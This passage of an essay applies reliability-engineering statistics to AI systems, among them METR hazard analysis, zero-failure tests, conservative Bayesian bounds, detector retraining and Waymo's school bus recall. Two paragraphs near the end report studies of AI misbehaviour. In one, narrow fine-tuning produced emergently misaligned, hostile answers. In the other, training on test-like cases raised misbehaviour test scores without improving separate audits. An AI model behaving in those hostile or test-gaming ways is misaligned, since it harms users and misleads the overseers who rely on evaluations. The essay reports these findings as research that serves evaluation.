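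METR's tasks vary in difficulty for AI, even among those that take humans a similar time. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than others of its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. Human time is also an uneven measure of exposure. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs.

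Ord had raised the problem in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026 Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what METR's curves can and cannot show. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness. In Zhao's model every task has its own level of difficulty, but the hazard on all of them follows the same Weibull shape k. Zhao proves that the right mixture of tasks can produce the same curve for any k equal to or greater than β. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a β of about 0.61. Its curve is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task, one that stays constant, or one that rises steeply.

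Hamilton's results have the same weakness. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53. Curves of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks, although in Zhao's model a fitted shape above 1 would imply that it rises.

### What repeated runs add

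METR runs each agent several times on each task, and Zhao uses the repeated runs to separate the two explanations. An agent that succeeds on half its runs may have a 50% chance of success on every task, in which case two runs of the same task both succeed a quarter of the time. Or it may always succeed on half the tasks and always fail the rest, in which case two runs of the same task both succeed half the time. The agreement between runs therefore shows how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task.

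Repeated runs of the same task can also help show whether the hazard rises or falls. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. This holds for each kind of task, so it also holds for any mixture of kinds. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the agent succeeds on both of two runs of the same one-hour task 48 percent of the time, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. Squaring the one-hour success rate of 64 percent would give only 40 percent.

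If the hazard falls within a task, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so the matching task is more than twice as long; if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long. In Zhao's model the ratio of the two lengths is 2^(1/k), so an analyst can estimate k from the distance between the two curves.

Zhao applied this method to METR's public data. No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses, though this doesn't prove that there is no falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the intervals lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. GPT-5's success rate for two runs matched its single-run success rate on tasks only about 1.2 times as long, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.4.

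The results from the newer release are less consistent. Nine of the ten most capable models again had intervals that pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, they did so for none of the ten. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

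The method depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent given the task's difficulty. If a server problem spoils several runs launched together, their outcomes will agree more than those of independent runs, and the hazard will appear to rise. Comparing runs from different batches reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not have distorted the mix. The test of direction also requires METR's curve to have the right form.

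Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, Zhao's result for the five models could simply mean that long tasks contain harder work. Zhao recommends cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly, which would distinguish an agent that becomes more likely to fail the longer it works from a task that is harder.

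The evidence therefore gives no good reason to expect an agent to become safer as it works, and some reason to suspect that it becomes less safe. The evidence also comes from models that are no longer the strongest. METR last added a model in May 2026, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Scoring each step of a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) took a more direct approach, using a program to check every step as nine models did artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with the number of steps roughly as a constant chance of error per step would predict. On a task that required following a chain of links, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The models were fairly old, such as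 GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and described this as a rising hazard. But these figures include steps taken after an agent's first error, and the agents rarely recovered from one. The share of correct steps would therefore fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant. To measure the hazard, an analyst should count only steps with no earlier error in the run.

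Errors seem to lead to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with repeated runs of the same tasks, in which an agent that had just strayed from the usual sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray on its next call. An agent's hazard may therefore depend on what has happened in the run as well as how long it has lasted.

The pattern also differs between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) had models play someone who has to wait about 20 simulated minutes without eating. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly gave in during the first two or three minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and again near the end. This task is very different from a supply mission, but assuming the same hazard shape for every learned component would have been wrong for at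 least two of these three models.

### Repeat and sort the cases before crediting growth

A test program's schedule can create the same illusion. Suppose testers run the supply vehicle's detector on 200 simulated routes. It fails at a rate of 1 per hour on half of the routes and 0.1 per hour on the other half. To save time, the testers drop a route as soon as the detector fails on it. They can expect about 73 failures in the first hour, 32 in the second and 16 in the third.

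Dividing by the hours driven doesn't solve the problem, because the rate still falls from 0.46 failures per hour to 0.29 and then 0.19. A Crow-AMSAA fit to these failures would show reliability growth even though nobody has changed the detector. It would also show growth if the test drivers stopped going out at dusk.

The remedy is to keep failed cases in the test and to run each case more than once before changing anything. Suppose testers stage 100 approaches to a person, each on two separate days, and the detector misses the person in 20 of the 200 runs. If all the approaches were equally difficult, the detector would miss both times on about one of them. If it misses both times on eight, those eight account for 16 of the 20 misses. Engineers then know where to look, and they know that the overall miss rate will drop sharply if a later test leaves those approaches out. Separate days matter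 for the same reason as METR's separate batches, since two runs in the same fog are likely to agree.

The program should credit growth only if the failure rate decreases for each kind of case, such as dusk or daylight, or if the new version fails less often on the same mix of cases. Repeated runs can show that the cases are mixed even when nobody recorded the condition that distinguishes them.

To check whether the hazard is constant within a mission, analysts need a failure log that also records the time since the mission began. They can then compare failure rates in early and late hours among missions of the same kind. A few failures aren't enough to tell, though. Suppose the vehicle spends equal time in the first and second halves of its missions, and 9 of its 12 failures come in the second half. If the hazard were constant, 9 or more would still fall in the second half about 7 percent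 of the time.

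## Working out how much testing would be enough

Programs test a system to find failure modes that engineers can then correct, and to demonstrate that the system meets its requirement. A test that suits one purpose can be unsuitable for the other. To find failure modes, testers should drive the supply vehicle wherever they expect trouble, but the failure rate on such routes is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary month. To demonstrate that the vehicle meets its requirement, they should drive it the way a unit would, which means many hours on tracks where nothing goes wrong. Testers therefore need to calculate how many hours are enough separately for each purpose.

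### The most that undiscovered faults can contribute

Suppose a fault causes r failures per hour on average. The chance that it causes none during T hours of testing is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. If the fault shows itself, engineers remove it. Otherwise it stays in the system and goes on causing r failures per hour. On average, it therefore contributes

r × e^(−rT)

failures per hour after the test. Testers almost always find a frequent fault, and a rare one does little harm even if they miss it. The worst faults are in between, as this example of a 1,000-hour test shows.

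| The fault causes one failure every | Chance that it survives the test | Average contribution per 1,000 hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.0005 failures |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.37 failures |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 0.09 failures |

The contribution is largest when r is 1/T, because the slope of r × e^(−rT) is (1 − rT) × e^(−rT), which is zero at that point. Its value there is 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that on average, so N faults together contribute at most

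N / (eT)

This worst-case bound comes from Bishop and Bloomfield's *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996). With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 0.037 failures per hour, which guarantees an MTBF of about 27 hours. Doubling the test time doubles the guaranteed MTBF. Planners can calculate the bound before testing starts because, unlike a growth curve, it uses no failure data.

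The guarantee applies to the average over many similar programs. If all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, about 37 would remain in a typical program, but one program in 45 would still have 47 or more, and therefore an MTBF of 21 hours or less.

The bound also assumes that engineers correct each fault perfectly at its first failure, that correcting one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, and that the operating profile never changes. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) relaxes the first assumption. If each fault causes d failures before engineers correct it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). With three failures per fault, the guaranteed MTBF drops from 27 hours to 9. The formula still doesn't cover corrections that create new faults.

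The main difficulty in using the bound is estimating N. For ordinary code, engineers can roughly estimate it from the length of the program, but they have no comparable method for a detector. They might count failures to detect people in ponchos at dusk as one failure mode or as ten. Splitting every mode into ten would make the guaranteed MTBF ten times lower. Retraining may also change every failure rate at once.

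We could guarantee a longer MTBF if we knew how widely the faults' failure rates vary. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) presents evidence that the failure rates of software faults spread over several orders of magnitude. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that this is because a program reaches a given line of code only by taking particular branches at many decision points, so the failure rate of a fault there is a product of many probabilities. With a spread typical of the operating systems they cite, the guaranteed MTBF in the example would be about 75 hours instead of 27.

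The explanation doesn't carry over directly to a typical neural network, which does much the same arithmetic on every image. Something similar might still hold, since a miss may require several conditions at once, such as a crouching figure, a poncho and dusk. A program would need to show this in its own data before claiming the tighter bound.

### A list of failure modes that never ends

The bound is useless if N is infinite, and nobody can be sure that a detector has finitely many failure modes. Suppose a system has infinitely many, with rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 failures per hour and so on, and engineers correct each mode perfectly after its first failure. The rates add up to only about 1.64 failures per hour because most modes are extremely rare. Adding r × e^(−rT) over all the modes gives a remaining failure rate of about 0.886/√T.

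| Test hours | Modes found | Remaining failures per hour | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0.089 | 11 hours |
| 400 | 35 | 0.044 | 23 hours |
| 1,600 | 70 | 0.022 | 45 hours |
| 6,400 | 141 | 0.011 | 90 hours |

Halving the remaining failure rate takes four times as much testing. Cumulative failures grow with the square root of test time, so the record looks like a Crow-AMSAA curve with a β of 0.5. The curve would fit well even though the engineers will never reach the end of the list.

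Testing can go on for a long time before the results show that the list of failure modes is finite. If only the first 100 of these modes existed, testers would find about 31 of them in 400 hours instead of 35, a difference that chance could easily produce. The MTBF would then be 29 hours instead of 23. After 6,400 hours, however, it would be about 350 hours instead of 90. A good fit at 400 hours therefore doesn't show whether the list is finite, although the value of the next 6,000 hours of testing depends on it.

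Real software can follow a similar curve. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give figures for a command and control system in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total running time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. The number of failures grew roughly as running time to the power of 0.48.

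Littlewood and Strigini attribute such diminishing returns to a finite number of faults, the most frequent of which tend to appear first. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Their explanation is plausible for code, but an unlimited number of faults would produce nearly the same figures.

### Using the modes seen only once

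Testers can estimate the combined rate of the undiscovered modes without knowing how many there are, provided they leave the system unchanged during the test and count repeats. A mode with rate r fails exactly once in T hours with probability rT × e^(−rT). This is T times r × e^(−rT), the mode's average contribution to the undiscovered failure rate. Adding over all the modes gives

failure rate of undiscovered modes ≈ number of modes seen exactly once / T

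Statisticians call this a Good–Turing estimate, and it works for finite and endless lists alike.

Suppose a frozen detector has 24 misses in 1,000 hours, and testers sort them into 14 modes, nine of which they have seen only once. Based on those nine, we can estimate that undiscovered modes cause about nine failures per 1,000 hours. Even if engineers perfectly corrected all 14 known modes, the detector would still fail about once every 111 hours. Because this estimate is based on only nine modes, the true rate could easily be 50% lower or higher.

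The same count can indicate whether few failure modes are left to find. In an unchanged system with the endless list, about half the modes found would have appeared only once, however long the test. With the 100-mode list, that share would fall to about a fifth after 6,400 hours.

The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how testers group the misses into modes. If they treat every miss as its own mode, all 24 count as seen once, and the estimate implies that correcting the known modes would achieve nothing. If they put all the misses into one mode, the estimate is zero. They should therefore write down the grouping rules before the test, as they should for B-modes.

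### Demonstrating a requirement without a failure

The simplest demonstration is to run the system for a fixed time and accept it only if it never fails. If the failure rate is constant and the MTBF is M, the chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−T/M). Planners who want a confidence of C set this chance to 1 − C for a system that only just meets the requirement, which gives

T = M × ln(1 / (1 − C))

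The test must last 1.6 times the required MTBF for 80 percent confidence and 3 times for 95 percent. For a required MTBF of 500 hours, that means about 805 or 1,498 hours, which several vehicles can share. At 95 percent confidence, a system below the required MTBF has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The probability that a system that passes meets the requirement also depends on how likely it was to meet it before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

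Zero-failure tests reject many good systems. A vehicle with a true MTBF of 1,500 hours, three times the requirement, would fail the 805-hour test 42 percent of the time. A vehicle would need an MTBF of about 7,600 hours to have a 90 percent chance of passing. A test in Roltsch's comparison that allows one failure in 1,497 hours gives the same 80 percent confidence but rejects the 1,500-hour vehicle 26 percent of the time.

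The way a program uses the confidence interval can also bias its decision toward rejecting or accepting systems. The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015), a chapter of its reliability study, considers two rules. If the whole interval has to lie above the requirement, many good systems fail. If the interval only has to include the requirement, a short test with a wide interval passes almost any system, so a program has an incentive to test less. The panel preferred to set a lowest acceptable reliability and compare the lower confidence bound with that, after weighing the consequences of rejecting a good system against those of accepting a bad one.

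The same arithmetic works for encounters with people. If a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 20,000, showing that it meets this limit with 95 percent confidence takes about 60,000 independent encounters without a miss. At 20 encounters an hour, that is 3,000 hours of driving.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much a failure-free test should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

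t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours, there is a 98 percent chance of completing a 24-hour mission, a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000.

Regulators of civil aircraft ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers would have to run a system for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on a single aircraft, to conclude that it had an even chance of running for another billion without one. The requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years of flying.

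Better statistics can't solve this problem, because a few thousand hours without a failure contain almost no information about events that happen once in a billion hours. A good track record adds only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and assessors knew nothing about it beforehand, they should estimate its chance of succeeding again at 11/12, or 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the larger system so that no complex software has to be so reliable. For example, the supply vehicle's program could add a simple bumper switch that cuts the power on contact, and lower the speed limit near people.

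Other writers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They replied in a retrospective on the paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), that they had never set one, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing has made far more simulated testing possible, but it has shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each result is correct. For a detector, the oracle is often a set of human labels, and a label error rate of one in 1,000 would obscure a miss rate of one in 20,000.

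### Adding earlier evidence with conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify a prior in such detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, the made-up details can largely determine the result.

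In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "90 percent confident that the failure rate meets the engineering goal." Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to self-driving cars, which sometimes fail during testing.

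If the test has no failures, the least favorable prior has only two possibilities: the system just meets the goal, or it just misses the requirement. The test time needed is then

T = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − g)

where p is the highest acceptable failure rate, g is the lower rate that the engineers aimed for, θ (theta) is the prior confidence that they achieved it, and C is the confidence required after the test.

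Zhao and colleagues start from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Under the zero-failure formula, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe. If the assessors were already 90 percent confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough. If they were only 10 percent confident of that, the car would need 476 million.

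For the supply vehicle, suppose the requirement is an MTBF of 500 hours and the goal is 5,000. Without prior evidence, the test takes 1,498 hours. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal, it takes about 415 hours, and with 50 percent, about 1,640. The prior evidence shortens the test only if it justifies more than about 56 percent confidence.

A skeptic could fairly object that anyone who is 90 percent confident that the vehicle is ten times better than required has assumed most of the conclusion. The method doesn't remove this objection, but it makes the assumption explicit. Under that assumption, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim better than the goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, but 90 percent confidence in the detector itself would be very hard to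 defend.

Failures during the test increase the amount of testing needed. In one of their examples, the assessors again have 90 percent prior confidence, but the cars cause 43 deaths during testing. The assessors then need about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the cars' death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion in an earlier RAND study that used classical statistics.

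The level of detail in the log also matters, because a vaguer log can make a system look better. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. It passes its test and then fails once. If the log records only that a failure occurred, enough further success restores the assessors' confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, and the assessors had no evidence that a good monitor would ever fail in that way, no amount of further success restores it. The supply vehicle's log should therefore always distinguish a missed person from a needless stop.

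### When the test leaves out unfamiliar inputs

All of these calculations assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use. The system described earlier has an MTBF of only 91 hours because it spends 1 percent of its time in unfamiliar conditions. If the requirement is an MTBF of 500 hours, the system would pass an 805-hour zero-failure test about once in 7,000 attempts when the test has the same mix of conditions as actual use. It would pass 45 percent of the time if tested only in familiar conditions, where it fails once per 1,000 hours.

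Omitting conditions from testing also undermines the search for failure modes. The r in e^(−rT) is a mode's rate during testing, but the harm depends on its rate in use. If a mode arises ten times as often in use as in testing, its worst-case contribution is ten times as large. No number of test hours can limit the contribution of a mode that cannot arise under the test conditions. Counting the modes seen only once doesn't help, because the count is evidence only about other modes that the same test could have revealed.

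Defense tests often have this weakness. The National Research Council's *Operational Test and Evaluation* (2015) compares results for 44 Army systems and notes that developmental tests often overstate how reliable a system will be in realistic use. Likely reasons include highly trained operators, scripted events that the operators know in advance, and the absence of enemy countermeasures. A detector has the same problems if the people in its tests are staff who wear bright vests and know where to stand.

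If testers know how the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in testing, they can adjust for it. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to calculate a confidence bound when the two differ. But the calculation can't account for a class of input that nobody has identified.

Assessors can instead state how confident they are that the new conditions are no harder. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim of human-level safety there. If the assessors are certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further testing. If they are 99 percent confident, they need another 19 million miles, and if they are 80 percent confident, they need another 170 million, more than twice the original distance.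 Assessors face the same problem with a new version of the software.

Makers of self-driving cars usually try to reduce the miles they have to drive by testing chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. A 2025 review by Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of testing lacks a statistical basis for deciding when to stop or estimating how much risk remains. A team can test every scenario on its list without learning how often the car will crash.

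Testing chosen scenarios also doesn't always find more of the problems that matter. Suppose a team can run 1,000 tests, there are 20 types of scenario, and the car's only weakness is that it fails in 5 percent of scenarios of one type. Testing every type equally has a 92 percent chance of revealing the weakness, however common that type is in real driving. Randomly sampling real driving has a 22 percent chance if the type makes up 0.5 percent of driving, but is almost certain to reveal the weakness if the type makes up 40 percent. An undiscovered weakness would also do far more harm if the type were that common.

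A team that doesn't know where its system's weaknesses are should probably do some of each kind of testing. Only tests sampled from the operating profile, or reweighted to match it, can support an estimate of the failure rate.

### What altered images can add

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so engineers often make their own by altering saved images. They can darken or blur a picture, add artificial rain, or cover part of a person with a tarpaulin, then run the detector on thousands of versions overnight. The original labels usually still apply because the person hasn't moved.

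These tests are good for finding weaknesses. If the detector misses 1 percent of people in the original pictures and 20 percent after engineers halve the brightness, the test team knows to schedule more drives at dusk. Engineers can also run two versions of the detector on the same altered images to see which one misses fewer people. For a military vehicle, the tests should include small changes designed to deceive the detector, because an enemy can look for changes that might never arise by chance. Hong and colleagues list such deliberate changes among the causes of AI failures.

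To convert the 20 percent into misses per hour in the field, engineers would need to know how often the vehicle encounters people in such light and whether a darkened photograph is a fair substitute for dusk. Real dusk also brings long shadows, headlights and a noisier camera signal. The team can check the substitute by photographing some of the same scenes at dusk and seeing whether the detector misses the same people. Ten versions of one photograph also don't count as ten encounters.

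For many mechanical parts, engineers can estimate reliability in normal use from harsher tests because they know which stress matters and how its effects build up. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software usually has no identifiable stress to which it responds smoothly, so they regarded stress testing as an aid to debugging rather than a way to measure reliability. A detector may respond more smoothly to changes in brightness than ordinary code does to changes in its inputs, but engineers can't assume it will respond smoothly when a person is wearing a poncho.

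Fully simulated scenes need a similar comparison with reality. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare a near-miss rate of 3.4 percent on the road (17 in 500 scenarios) with 2.25 percent in comparable simulated scenarios (45 in 2,000). They would accept the simulator only if they were 95 percent confident that the two rates were within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83 percent confidence. Even a simulator that passes may produce different failures from those on the road. If failures are rare, a small road sample will probably contain none, so a simulator that leaves out the scenes in which the vehicle fails would match it just as well.

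## Treating retraining as the fix

The supply vehicle's engineers correct a leaking seal by changing the rubber, and they usually correct a detector that misses people by retraining it on more images. Pan and colleagues, who adapt reliability engineering to AI, count retraining as a fix in a growth program, along with changes to a system's policies and tighter limits on its actions. Retraining also meets the Department of Defense's definition of a fix, because it changes the design.

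But retraining replaces the whole detector. Engineers often don't know how much it will reduce the failure mode they want to fix, and they have little reason to assume, as mode-based growth models do, that the other modes will stay the same.

### From a missed soldier to a new version

Suppose the engineers have ruled out bugs and wrong labels and suspect the training images included too few people like the missed soldier. They first reproduce the failure with an exact copy of the detector that was on the vehicle, including its weights, confidence threshold and image-processing code. Without the exact version, they could spend weeks studying a failure that the current detector no longer has.

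The engineers then need a hypothesis specific enough to test. The soldier was crouching, in a poncho, at dusk, so they photograph people in all eight combinations of posture, clothing and light. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of standing people at dusk, 5 percent of crouching people in daylight and 40 percent of people who crouch in ponchos at dusk. Adding dusk images in general would then help little, because the detector fails mainly on the combination. They should also record at this stage which later misses will count as the same failure mode.

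Next they collect images of 50 people, in different places and on different evenings. Before training, they set aside every image of 15 of those people and every image taken where those 15 posed. If they split the images at random instead, one frame could end up in the training set and another from the same second in the set held back. Computer-generated people can be added to the training set, but the images set aside should be real.

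The team can then train from random weights on the old and new images together, or continue training from the current weights. Continuing on the new images alone is quick, but the network tends to lose some of its earlier skill because training no longer penalizes errors on the old images. Mixing in old images reduces this forgetting but doesn't rule it out.

The images set aside show whether the new version detects people like the soldier. The engineers also run both versions on a large collection of other scenes the vehicle meets, and list each case where the results differ. Cases that only the old version handled correctly are regressions. Finally, they drive the vehicle, because other software depends on the detector's output. A tracker tuned to the old detector's confidence scores might discard good boxes from the new one.

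### When 60 corrected errors are worth 20

Suppose the collection has 10,000 cases and the old detector gets 100 of them wrong. The new version corrects 60 of those errors but makes 40 new ones. Engineers who rerun only the 100 failed cases calculate a fix effectiveness of 0.6. Over the whole collection, errors fell from 100 to 80, so the true reduction is 0.2.

The 0.6 may be accurate for one failure mode, but a fix effectiveness factor covers only that mode, and PM2 has no other input for the 40 new errors. A program that uses such a model for a retrained component should therefore enter the net reduction in errors.

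The difference has a large effect on the vehicle's growth potential, which was 208 hours with an initial MTBF of 50 hours, a management strategy of 0.95 and an effectiveness of 0.8. At 0.6 the ceiling is 116 hours. At 0.3 it is

50 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 70 hours

and at 0.2 it is 62 hours. These figures assume that every fix on the vehicle is equally weak. If the detector causes a fifth of the failures, and its fixes have an effectiveness of 0.3 while the mechanical fixes keep theirs of 0.8, the ceiling is about 147 hours.

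Even 10,000 test cases are barely enough to show that the new version is better. The two versions differ on 100 cases, and the new one handles 60 of those correctly. If the two were equally reliable, the new one would do at least this well by chance about 3 percent of the time. If engineers recheck only 500 of the 9,900 cases that the old version handled correctly, they can expect to find two of the 40 regressions, and about 13 percent of the time they will find none.

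The count also treats all cases as equally common. If each kind of scene that the new version newly gets wrong occurs twice as often in use as each kind it corrected, the new version will miss more people than the old one did.

Repeating only the failed tests can make a fix look effective even if it changed nothing. Suppose the detector has a 20 percent chance of missing a person on each of 100 staged approaches, because small differences in light and path affect detection. It will miss about 20. If the drivers repeat those 20 approaches with the same detector, it will miss about four, for an apparent fix effectiveness of 0.8. Replaying saved images avoids this problem. For live approaches, the team should repeat the failed ones with both the old and new detectors and compare the miss rates.

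Teams also tend to train several new versions and keep the best. If each of five versions really corrects half the errors, and the team compares them on 50 test images, the winner will appear to correct about 58 percent on average, assuming their results vary independently. A second set of images that the team didn't use to pick the winner would give a fair estimate.

The same thing happens more slowly over many rounds of retraining against one test collection. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, call this the pesticide paradox, a term from software testing. Developers who debug a system until it passes a set of tests have removed only the bugs those tests can find, so bugs that differ very slightly from the test cases can survive.

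### Side effects of changing a model

Machine learning engineers have known about regressions for a long time. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues (2015) summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything." The influence of each input on a model's output depends on the other inputs, so changing one can alter the influence of all the rest. They also warned against training a second model to correct the first one's errors, because later improvements to the first can then make the combination worse. They based these lessons on experience at Google and did not measure how often an update causes regressions.

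In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2021) measure regressions in image classifiers, which they call "negative flips." They observe that a new model with a lower overall error rate can still have many of them. They train the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one classified correctly. This reduces negative flips but does not eliminate them, so a program that adopts this method still needs the full recheck.

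More recent work shows that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave essentially none. Nobody would choose such data for a fix, so the 20 percent is not an estimate of what ordinary retraining does. But a team that tested the model only on coding would have missed the change.

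Retraining can also have too narrow an effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Broader training carried over better. Teaching the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why.

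A detector is very different from a language model, so engineers should borrow this result's method rather than its exact training recipe. If they retrain on images of crouching people in ponchos and hold some out for testing, the detector may do well on the held-out images and still miss a soldier under a camouflage net. A separate team could catch that failure by designing its own test without seeing the new training images. Adding many kinds of half-hidden people to the training set might work better than adding more ponchos, but the engineers would have to try both.

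### Waymo's school buses

One unusually well-documented software fix in the field comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove past while the signals were still on.

The failure began as a regression, which Waymo describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had long included features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The failure then appeared in the yielding behavior, where a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move off.

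The first known event came on September 22. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. The company validated it and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The new software was meant to stop cars from putting clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus. It also changed other behavior around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the problem, the last from November 14, and no collisions. It filed the recall on December 10.

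The fix was completely effective, judged by those 12 citations. Waymo did not say whether its engineers retrained a model or changed a hand-written priority, so the case is evidence about updating a system with learned parts rather than about retraining alone.

By early December, Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, using cameras on its buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo's November 5 letter offering reassurance about software updates. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the new software, which wasn't fully installed until November 17, but that delay can't explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* put the district's total at 24,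 with the most recent on three dates in December and on January 12. Federal investigators later added a March 25 pass, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

The January 12 event differed from the pattern Waymo described in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms as children boarded.

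This event is a recurrence if the failure mode is "passes a stopped school bus." Under a narrower definition, "moves off to avoid blocking the bus," it belongs to a different mode, and the November fix may have worked as intended. Waymo could defend the narrower definition on engineering grounds, but parents in Austin would reasonably use the broader one, and so should a reliability program that has to meet a requirement about stopping for buses.

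In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the school bus violations. The remedy did not end them, but it may have made them much rarer.

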